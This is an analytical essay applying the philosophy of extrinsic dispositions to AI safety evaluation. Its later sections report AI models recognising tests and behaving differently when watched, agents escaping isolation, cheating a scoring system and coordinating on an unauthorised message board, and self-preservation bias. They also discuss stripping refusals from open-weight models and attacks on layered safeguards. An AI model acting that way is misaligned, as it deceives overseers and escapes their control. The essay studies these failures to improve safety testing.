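Whether smaller classes would raise a school's test scores depends partly on things outside the classroom, such as how many good teachers live nearby. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that many dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings in this way. If she is right, Lewis was wrong to assume that exact duplicates under the same laws share all their dispositions.

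One of the main examples is Sydney Shoemaker's key, which is disposed to open his front door but loses this disposition if a locksmith replaces the lock, even though the key itself doesn't change. McKitrick added the examples of weight, vulnerability, visibility and recognisability. To show that a disposition is extrinsic, we need two exact duplicates under the same laws, only one of which has it. The table gives invented pairs of this kind, and its last column lists a related disposition that both duplicates have.

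| Disposition | Duplicates that differ in it | Related disposition they share |
|---|---|---|
| Power to open a certain door | Two identical keys, one before the locksmith's visit and one after | To open locks of a certain shape |
| Weight | Two identical bricks, one on Earth and one on the Moon | To press on a scale with a certain force in a gravitational field of a certain strength |
| Vulnerability | Two identical unarmed ships, one of them with an escort | To sink if a torpedo hits |
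| Visibility | Two identical coins, one on a table and one under a cup | To be seen by someone who looks in good light with nothing in the way |

Defenders of Lewis's assumption can reply that only the dispositions in the last column are real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shoemaker himself thought that "disposed to open Shoemaker's front door" does not express a genuine property. Others say the phrase is a roundabout way of referring to the disposition to open locks of that shape. Defenders who reply this way describe the stimulus more fully, as Lewis did for poisons.

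McKitrick argued that this reply fails, and the encyclopedia also describes her examples as hard to dismiss. One reason to agree with her is that the key can lose its extrinsic disposition and keep the intrinsic one, and someone locked out of the house needs to know about the one it has lost. The reply shows at most that each extrinsic disposition has an intrinsic one behind it.

Park (2017), in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, defends the older view that dispositions are intrinsic. He proposes that an object has a disposition if and only if it would interact with another object in a certain way under a certain condition. He says this fits our intuition that an object would keep its dispositions even if nothing else existed. That is plausible for fragility, but a key alone in the universe would have no power to open Shoemaker's door, because the door would not exist. The definition also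 seems to allow extrinsic dispositions, since whether the key would turn Shoemaker's lock depends on which lock he has.

Some dispositional words apply to a thing only in certain surroundings, while others apply regardless. A coin under a cup is not visible, but a glass in a padded box is still fragile. "Dangerous" is often used like "fragile", so a tiger in a cage is still a dangerous animal. "Safe" often depends on surroundings, as "visible" does, because walking past the tiger is safe only while the cage is shut.

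In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis notes that a disposition involving two things can belong to either thing or to both together. If he would see yellow on meeting a certain disc, we can say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the two together are disposed to respond when they meet. Similarly, the key and the lock together are disposed to open the door when someone turns the key. Any exact duplicate of the pair shares this disposition, so a disposition that is extrinsic to the key can be intrinsic to the larger system of key and lock.

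### Two copies of one AI model

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, that its developers set by training it on examples. Suppose a company runs two copies with identical parameters. One has no network access, and a filter checks everything it writes. The other has no filter and can send emails and make payments.

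Given the same input, the two copies are equally likely to write an instruction to pay £1,000 to a stranger, but only the second is disposed to cause the payment. By the duplicate test, the disposition to write the instruction is intrinsic to the model, while the disposition to cause the payment is extrinsic.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that few questions about AI safety can be answered by looking at the model alone. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal's email tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, and the harmful part is the linked page, which the model can't access. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They recommend putting the main defences elsewhere, for example in software that scans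 incoming mail.

They apply the argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents and several other kinds of failure. They also accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. The argument is also weaker when one model writes both the email and the fraudulent page, because its task then contains the evidence of fraud.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to change the model and sometimes the system or the setting. This is compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say. Even if safety depends on surroundings, changing the model may still be a good way to improve it. A key's power to open a door depends partly on the lock, but one can still remove that power by filing down the key.

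### Safety as a property of whole systems

Engineers reached a similar view of safety long before language models existed. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field of system safety, holds that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and procedures as well as its machines. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies her work to AI.

Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability, which a single component can have. Dobbe illustrates the difference with two cases. A facial recognition system that identifies people very accurately may help a malicious user persecute them. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet planes fly safely because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Reliable components are therefore neither enough for safety nor always necessary.

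Dobbe concludes that AI models cannot be safe in isolation. He also reports Leveson's view that claims about software safety are meaningless without the software's context. Leveson's view is too strong if it means every such claim must concern one particular setting. Someone could claim that a model will not help cause a certain harm in any setting of a stated kind. This claim has a clear meaning, but like any claim of robustness, it needs evidence from many settings.

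Later work mostly agrees that context matters, but it describes different ways it can matter. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) says participants agreed that the same action may be a minor inconvenience in one place and a catastrophe in another. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. The robot may be equally disposed to spill water in both places, so that only the consequences differ.

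*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) focuses on how context changes the behaviour itself. Prompts, retrieved documents and tools strongly affect what a model does. Testers can investigate this by giving the same model different inputs. But they cannot learn from laboratory tests, however thorough, what surroundings a system will be used in, such as who lives in the house where the robot will work.

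*AI Safety* (2026) separates failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight through which it acts, and proposes safeguards for both. This is closer to Cullen's position than to the claim that safety never depends on the model. A model that tends to misinterpret its goals may do so in every system that uses it, though how much harm follows will depend on the system.

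### Measuring what a model is disposed to do

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, propose a way to measure the part that belongs to the AI system. They treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions and describe both with one expression:

p(v | π, θ)

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as giving a correct answer, p is its probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The symbol π stands for the features of the context that may influence the behaviour, such as the number of steps in a problem. θ stands for the properties of the system itself, which the tester holds fixed and does not need to understand. The whole expression is the probability that a system with properties θ will show behaviour v in context π, and the disposition is how this probability changes as π changes.

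A capability is a disposition that is more or less likely to show itself depending on how demanding the task is. A propensity is a disposition for which that likelihood depends on incentives, such as whether the user offers a moral justification or whether someone seems to be monitoring the conversation. A model might be able to write a computer virus but have little propensity to do so.

Voudouris and colleagues set out four steps for measuring a disposition, which they illustrate with arithmetic:

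1. Define the subject. The tester might choose a particular model without access to a calculator.
2. Form a hypothesis about which features of the context affect the behaviour. For arithmetic, these might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how much carrying the sum requires.
3. Measure those features without using the system's results. Otherwise, "difficult" would mean only "whatever this system gets wrong".
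4. Vary the features, repeat the tests and estimate how the probability of a correct answer changes.

They contrast this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that usually produce a single score. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 95 per cent of two-step problems and 30 per cent of ten-step problems. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it scores:

(0.5 × 95) + (0.5 × 30) = 62.5 per cent

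If three-quarters of the problems have two steps, it scores:

(0.75 × 95) + (0.25 × 30) = 78.75 per cent

The model is the same in both tests. Manley and Wasserman's analysis had the same difficulty with weighting cases. Voudouris and colleagues avoid choosing weights by reporting the result for each kind of problem, but anyone who wants a single figure for how the model will perform in use still has to choose them.

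Their example of a propensity is less successful. They say it concerns honesty under pressure, but they propose to measure whether the system gives forbidden advice. A system could honestly explain how to do something dangerous, or refuse and lie about why. The example therefore measures willingness to comply with forbidden requests. This is a mistake about v, and it shows that the first thing to check in such a measurement is whether the behaviour matches the name of the disposition.

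Some behaviours are too dangerous to test directly. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing models on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. But engineers have well-tested theories of materials, and nobody yet has a comparable theory of which features make a task hard for a language model or lead the model to behave deceptively. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge this and say the main difficulty is finding features that the harmless and dangerous tasks share.

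Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give a simpler account, on which a model has the capability to do something, roughly, if it would reliably succeed if it tried. The word "try" separates a model that cannot do something from one that merely does not, much as Voudouris and colleagues separate demands from incentives. But this conditional gives only a yes or no for each task, while the function also shows where performance starts to decline.

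Both accounts need a definition of success. A model behind a filter may write a complete set of dangerous instructions that no user ever receives. This counts as success if the behaviour in question is writing the instructions, but not if it is delivering them.

### The glass and the box

Voudouris and colleagues warn testers not to confuse the fragility of a glass with the fragility of a glass in a protective box. "The model" can mean the bare program, the program with its instructions and filters, or a complete product with search tools and fact-checking. A bare model may be able to produce harmful content that the product blocks. In their view, the bare model still has that disposition, and a tester who examines the product is measuring a different system. They recommend that every evaluation cover the system people use, and say that safety evaluations may also need to examine the bare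 model more thoroughly, since a strong enough shake can still break a glass in its box.

They also define dispositions as intrinsic, though oddly one of the works they cite for this definition is McKitrick's paper arguing that some dispositions are extrinsic. The definition still suits what they want to measure. Because π already includes the context, exact copies of a model have the same function wherever they are. As in the reply about Shoemaker's key, the surroundings are treated as part of the stimulus.

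The definition does not suit most claims about safety, because these also concern which contexts will occur. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations and in 5 per cent of those where the user presses it with a moral justification. If users press it in 1 per cent of conversations, the overall rate is:

(0.99 × 0.1) + (0.01 × 5) = 0.149 per cent

If they press it in 40 per cent of conversations, the rate is:

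(0.6 × 0.1) + (0.4 × 5) = 2.06 per cent

The second rate is about 14 times the first, although the model's function is the same. If a filter stopped 90 per cent of the advice in the second setting, the rate there would still be 0.206 per cent, which is higher than the first setting's rate without a filter. The calculation weights results by how common each context is, as the transport formula does for populations.

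Enlarging the subject to include the users and everything the model can affect would make safety intrinsic again, because an exact duplicate of that whole would be equally safe. But no other workplace or country is an exact duplicate, so this does not help anyone decide whether a result from one place applies in another. It is more useful to choose a subject that people can copy and test, and to describe its surroundings separately.

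Published safety arguments do not always do this. The AI developer Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use and setting) based on a model's inability to scheme (roughly, to pursue hidden aims). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found it unclear whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment" but gave few details about which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight.

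To be testable, a safety claim has to name the model version and the instructions, filters and tools that count as part of the subject. It also has to specify the harm, who will use the system and for what, which networks and accounts it can reach, and who will supervise it. It matters little whether a filter counts as part of the subject or part of the surroundings, as long as the claim mentions it. These details also show when a claim has expired. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many applications rely on models that an outside supplier can update, and that the application's owner has no control over these updates. After such an update, the earlier tests no longer cover the system in use, and the owner needs new evidence that their results still hold.

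## Safety dispositions that people or AI systems defeat on purpose

A supplier who updates a model may undo a safety result by accident. Other people try to undo such results on purpose, and a record of few accidents is a poor guide to whether they will succeed. Manley and Wasserman's concrete block is sturdy, but someone who knows about its one weak corner can break it on the first try. When an agent chooses the cases, the rarity of failures matters less than whether the agent can find one and bring it about. A fink, mask or mimic that an agent supplies on purpose is a deliberate interferer.

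### Masking a hazard or removing its basis

An engineer can make a dangerous thing safer by masking the hazard, as the boron rods do in the uranium pile, or by removing its causal basis, for example by taking away most of the uranium. Both measures prevent a chain reaction, so a test that checks only for a chain reaction cannot show which one was used.

Inserting the rods and removing the uranium leave an attacker with different work to do. If the rods are in place, everything else a reaction needs is already there, and the attacker only has to interfere with the rods. This is interference with an interferer, like the spray that would stop the protein in Ashwell's fruit from hiding the sour taste. If the uranium is gone, disabling the safety equipment won't start a reaction, and the attacker has to bring more uranium.

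Masking a disposition may protect better than removing its causal basis, because a well-guarded mask may be harder to defeat than a missing ingredient is to buy. A causal basis usually has several parts, and an attacker needs to supply only the missing ones. An attacker who brings oxygen to Lewis's canister, for example, does not need to bring fuel.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notified Volkswagen that it had broken the Clean Air Act. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the company had equipped some diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service, reports that Volkswagen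 admitted installing the software in nearly half a million vehicles.

The software was a deliberately built fink that, like Martin's machine with the dead wire, made a car run cleanly only during a test. The laboratory readings were correct about the car during the test but misleading about the car on the road. Unlike the dead wire, the car always had the equipment it needed to run cleanly, so one could also say the software masked the equipment's effect during normal driving. On either description, the car as a whole had a stable disposition to run cleanly in test conditions and not elsewhere.

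The test would have given clean results however often it was repeated. Measurements in a different setting exposed the problem. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions in use, and regulators then uncovered the software.

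Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled similar charges in 1998 for more than a billion dollars. Their trucks passed federal tests but emitted up to three times the legal limit on the highway. The article adds that laboratory tests are partly to blame because their conditions are easy to predict.

### Reformulated OxyContin

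OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that slowly releases the opioid oxycodone. Some people misused it by defeating the slow release to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pill with a version designed to resist this. The new pill contained the same drug, so the change masked the hazard without removing its basis.

The mask worked fairly well on the pill itself. In a survey of people entering treatment for opioid dependence, Theodore Cicero and colleagues reported in 2012 that the share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 35.6 per cent before the change to 12.8 per cent 21 months after it, but that heroin use rose.

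The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula then tried to measure how much of the rise in heroin deaths was due to the new pill. Every state received it at the same time, so they compared states where many people had misused OxyContin before 2010 with states where few had. After the change, but not before, heroin deaths rose more in the first group, as expected if the new pill drove people to heroin. In 2018 they estimated that the reformulation could explain up to 80 per cent of a threefold increase in heroin deaths.

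William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power found in 2019 that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the change, and climbed faster where heroin had been easier to get. They estimated that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented, so the combined death rate did not fall. Both studies assume that nothing else, such as a growing supply of cheap heroin, pushed up heroin deaths in the same places at the same time. Because the rise began abruptly, such a trend is less likely to explain all of it.

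Many of these users didn't need to defeat the new pill because they could switch to another drug. Withdrawing OxyContin altogether would have removed the hazard's basis from the pharmacy but left the same people dependent on opioids and the same dealers selling heroin. For predicting deaths, the difference between masking the hazard and removing it mattered less than whether one considered the pill alone or the larger system of pills, users and dealers. That system apparently did not become safer, although the pill did.

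### Refusals and missing knowledge in language models

Developers usually train a language model on a vast amount of text, then train it to refuse dangerous requests. If the model still contains the dangerous knowledge, the refusals mask the hazard. The mask is part of the model, so Handfield would deny that the model as a whole is still disposed to give dangerous help. But an attacker cares whether the model still contains the basis for such help, and Handfield and his opponents can agree on whether it does.

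Some developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone with suitable computers can then train these open-weight models further, and the developers cannot recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from models whose parameters stay private.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how well refusals survive tampering in 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences against it. They applied nine kinds of tampering and looked for the settings that made each model most harmful without lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether a model complied with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers were. Every model's worst rating was above 0.74. The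 most promising of the five defences lowered the worst rating by 0.12, but the model with that defence scored only about 18 per cent on the general test before any tampering, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended version.

The limit on lost ability makes these results more informative. Without it, one model's score on the general test fell from 59 to 18 per cent, and Hossain and colleagues doubt that a model in that state could give much practical help with harmful tasks. If a model agrees to help but has lost the ability to do so, its agreement is not evidence that refusals had been hiding useful knowledge. Hossain and colleagues also found that further training for harmless purposes weakened refusals, so some of these safeguards fail even when nobody is attacking them.

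O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to remove the basis instead. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9 per cent from a later stage. To test the models safely, they asked questions about related but less dangerous biology. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects.

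They then retrained the models on text from the field they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the parameters) of this retraining, covering about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Attackers had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that filtering removes a basis. They retrained the models on ordinary text unrelated to dangerous biology, which can wear away a mask without supplying the missing facts. A safeguard they had added to an unfiltered model after its main training soon stopped working, while the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects did not increase. This resembles Tugby's test, in which someone removes the suppressing part and adds nothing else.

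Like the canister, the filtered models lacked only one ingredient of the basis, and a prompt could supply it. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, then gave the models each question along with the abstract that answered it. The filtered models answered well, much as the unfiltered one did. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous material, prevented this, so it is a useful addition to filtering. But no defence they tested, alone or in combination, withstood retraining combined with information in the prompt.

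How much this weakness matters depends on how hard the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can search for the right documents may gain little from having a model read them. They caution that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be collecting suitable text, and report that the harmless stand-in material and its tests cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were small, their questions were mostly multiple-choice, and a stronger attack might have succeeded sooner.

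Filtering training data also seems to work better against knowledge than against propensities. Specific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning them. But a model needs no rare information to produce insults or try to comply with a harmful request, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably protect against such behaviour.

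### How durable is ignorance?

In later experiments, the effects of filtering consistently lasted longer than those of removing knowledge afterwards, but estimates of how much protection filtering gives differ. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Its 1.8-billion-parameter models needed about 13 times as much retraining to recover after this filtering as after a leading method of removing knowledge from a finished model.

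In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as the subject. They filtered out medical documents and, at intervals during the original training, adjusted the model to predict some of those documents worse. A model of about a billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical retraining to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed with filtering alone. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the experiments differ in model size, subject and what counts as recovery. *DETER* measured how well a model predicts text, while *Deep Ignorance* measured whether it answers questions. A claim that a safeguard withstands a certain amount of retraining therefore has to specify what the attacker is trying to recover.

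Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute how O'Brien and colleagues explained their result. Rosati's team took the models from *Deep Ignorance*, changed how their parameters are expressed without changing what the models do, and then retrained them. With this change, the filtered model did as well as the ordinary unfiltered one on the questions used in the retraining. When the team changed the unfiltered model instead, it recovered more slowly than the ordinary filtered one.

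They infer that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own, but their evidence is too limited for so strong a conclusion. They retrained each version three times, with 293 updates each time, whereas O'Brien and colleagues ran up to 10,000 steps. On questions left out of the retraining, the changed filtered model scored 54 per cent and the ordinary unfiltered one 60 per cent. That gap could be due to chance or to a remaining benefit of filtering. They are right, however, about the more general point that knowing something and being able to learn it quickly are different dispositions, and that removing the basis of the first can leave the basis of the second intact.

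### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to write their software, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three families of private models, the newest scored highest.

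Asking a model directly whether it is being tested may reveal more awareness than it would show unprompted, and does not show whether the model acts on that awareness. A model can also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of any of the six models it examined. The AI developer Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its earlier models did. It also reports that another recent model, Claude Mythos 5, has significant awareness of being tested that it does not always put into words.

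Recognition distorts a test only if behaviour depends on it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of the cases it treats as tests and in 5 per cent of the others. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the testers will measure:

(0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 5) = 1.8 per cent

If it mistakes 10 per cent of real use for a test, the true rate in use will be:

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 5) = 4.6 per cent

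A larger test of the same kind would only estimate the wrong figure more precisely. If the model misbehaved equally often whether or not it recognised a test, its skill at recognising tests would not distort the estimate.

To find out whether a model's behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested, researchers suppress the internal activity that accompanies this recognition and see what changes. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that when OpenAI and Apollo Research removed models' awareness of testing in 2025, misbehaviour reliably increased. Anthropic found a weaker effect in Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company describes modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, and limited effects on its other tests.

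By contrast, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing awareness of being tested did not increase self-preservation bias in the two models where this was feasible. Strengthening that awareness in one of them, however, reduced its bias score from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. That model had rarely mentioned being tested, so there may have been little awareness to suppress. These results suggest that the original measurement was roughly right, but that the test could mislead if a later model recognised it more often. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did.

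Some of the disagreement may come from treating all awareness of being tested as the same. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates recognising a safety test from recognising an ability test. Models refused more often when they mentioned either kind of test, but this was only a correlation. Whether models showed awareness, and which kind, varied between prompts, so a suspicious request might cause both the refusal and the remark about testing.

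Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested is a better test than a correlation, but it may change more than researchers intend. Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test could be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises attempts at misuse. If so, the model would be just as cautious with real users, and suppressing that caution would make it look worse than it is in practice. Volkswagen's investigators could settle a similar question by measuring cars on the road. Evaluators of AI models often can't make a comparable check, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

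### The July 2026 incident

A test can also fail because the system under test interferes with the arrangements around it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models did this during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. The models got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

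The isolation was a mask because it was supposed to keep the effects of the models' hacking ability from reaching anyone outside, but did not reduce the ability itself. The models were also operating under reduced safeguards. Evaluators have reason to reduce safeguards, because they cannot measure how well a model can attack a system if it refuses to try. But this removes one mask, so the evaluators depend more on the others.

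OpenAI let two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at its offices investigating what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a post of the same title that about 1,200 agents (copies of models that act through software tools) ran in separate environments between 7 and 13 July and communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the evaluation, and they spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the results, including by trying to alter its records.

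The cheating worked like a mimic, because it was meant to produce a passing score without the achievement that the score was supposed to record. The number of agents also mattered. Suppose that each agent has one chance in 1,000 of finding a way out of its environment. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

When one AI agent finds a way past a safeguard, the discovery frees only that agent unless it can communicate with others. If the agents share a message board, all of them can use what it found. Testing a single agent in a single environment, even many times, would not reveal the group's disposition to spread discoveries.

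Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In its technical report, OpenAI maintains that the guardrails it uses in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may well be true, but those guardrails were not operating at the time, so the claim is about what would have happened if they had been. Even if they had detected the attack, they might not have stopped it, and they would have had to work against agents that were already looking for ways around the controls they met.

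## Whether a safety argument can rest on a disposition

OpenAI's claim about its public guardrails ascribes a disposition to them: they would have detected the July attack if they had been running. Many safety claims have this form, and a sceptic can object to all of them in the same way:

1. The system is disposed to stay safe.
2. A thing can have a disposition that does not show itself, because an interferer can block or remove it.
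3. An agent with a reason to cause harm can search for such an interferer and supply it.
4. So the system's disposition to stay safe does not show that it will do no harm, unless no interferer within the agent's reach would defeat that disposition.

The packed cup and the sorcerer's glass support the second line, and Volkswagen's software is one of several real cases that support the third. A defender could strengthen the first line by claiming that the system is disposed to stay safe even when someone interferes. A successful attack would then show that the system never had this disposition, so the sceptic could no longer say that it was present but defeated. But the defender would have to prove this stronger claim, and ordinary tests provide little evidence for it.

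The argument does not undermine most everyday reliance on dispositions. A bridge engineer mainly needs to know how often dangerous conditions occur, because nobody directs wind or rust at the bridge's weakest bolt.

### One failure in 10,000

Suppose a safeguard on an AI system stops all but 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, and those exceptions always get through. If someone sends n harmful requests at random, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

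| How the agent chooses requests | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| One at random | 0.01% |
| 1,000 at random | 9.5% |
| 10,000 at random | 63% |
| 50,000 at random | 99.3% |
| One that the agent knows will work | Nearly 100% |

Partial knowledge also helps an attacker. If the attacker can narrow the search to a hundredth of the possible requests and all the failures are among them, 100 tries give a 63 per cent chance of success. If every request had the same small chance of getting through, as when a glass survives a blow by luck, knowledge would not help and the attacker would have to keep trying.

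Random testing measures only the first kind of risk in the table. About 30,000 random tests without a failure would justify 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 request in 10,000 gets through, but they would not show how hard it is to find one that does.

Gerald Brown and Tony Cox argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for accidents, is generally unjustified for terrorist attacks, because attackers gather information and compare their options before they act. Defenders' probabilities reflect what the defenders know, but attackers act on their own information, so an estimate can mislead even if the experts behind it are unbiased and well calibrated.

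Suppose one of a building's ten doors is unlocked and the guards do not know which. They are right to give each door a 10 per cent chance of being unlocked, but a burglar who watched the cleaners leave will get in on the first try. Brown and Cox recommend defences that hedge against the different probabilities that attackers might act on.

Probabilities are still useful if they take account of what the attacker might know. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an attacker knows a request that works, and that otherwise the attacker sends one at random. The chance of harm is:

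(0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 5.01 per cent

Nearly all of this risk comes from the chance that the attacker knows a request on which the safeguard fails. Making the safeguard ten times as reliable on random requests would hardly reduce the risk, unless the improvement happened to cover that request.

### Claims that name their interferers

Cryptographers deal with the sceptic's "unless" by stating which attackers a claim covers. A typical claim is that no attacker limited to t steps of computation can break a cipher with probability greater than a tiny number ε. A key of 128 binary digits has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Trying them all at a trillion guesses per second would take about ten billion billion years.

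The cipher still has a failing case, because anyone with the key can read the message immediately. But it protects the message because searching for the key takes too long. If a safeguard fails in 1 case in 10,000, someone searching for a failure might find one within an afternoon.

The limit on computation also avoids the dilemma about ceteris paribus clauses. We can state the limit without listing every method of attack, and we can measure how much computation an attack uses without knowing whether it succeeds, so the security claim does not reduce to "secure unless something breaks it".

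Cryptographic security claims also have gaps. Most assume, without proof, that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, and they cover only certain kinds of access. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that attackers could work out secret keys by timing a computer's calculations, a method the usual claims did not cover.

Nobody can yet make a claim about a language model's behaviour comparable to a cryptographic one, and Anthropic, discussing safety cases, considers a mathematical guarantee probably infeasible. Developers can still state limits they have tested. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining. But that result covers only the methods the researchers tried, whereas a cryptographic claim, if true, covers every method within its limit, including those nobody has invented.

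### Removing the hazard or limiting the search

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to credible AI advisers.

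An argument from inability avoids much of the sceptic's objection, but an attacker might supply what is missing, as with the uranium. Removing a dangerous ability may also remove useful ones.

Inability can also be hard to establish. Anthropic considers a hypothetical model whose developers cannot rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or that it could deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. A low score would be weak evidence that the model lacked the ability.

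If the hazard has to stay, defenders can try to cut the search short. Suppose that after each failed request there is a 1 per cent chance that the defenders notice the attacker and block all further requests. The attacker's chance of succeeding before this happens is:

0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999 × 0.99) ≈ 1 per cent

Without detection, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed. But if 100 attackers search separately with detection in place, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 63 per cent. Detection also does little to stop someone who already knows a request that works, or who can practise on a private copy of the model.

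When the attacker is the AI system itself, catching failed attempts also helps show what the system tends to do. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants developers to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. This makes sense, because a developer who counted only completed attacks would be measuring how well the safeguards mask that tendency.

### Several safeguards

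Suppose that a harmful request has to get past three safeguards, each of which fails in 1 per cent of cases. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one case in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Independence requires that a case that defeats one safeguard be no more likely than any other case to defeat the next. Using three different products does not ensure this, since all three might miss a request in an unusual language. If a request that gets past one safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of getting past each of the others, the figure becomes:

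0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025

That is one case in 400, which is 2,500 times as many.

An attacker can do better still by learning from failures, if they can see which safeguard stopped a request and keep the part that got past the earlier ones. Defeating each safeguard then takes about 100 tries on average, so the attacker needs about 300 tries instead of a million. Safeguards against a deliberate interferer therefore also need to hide their results, and a method that defeats one must not help defeat the others.

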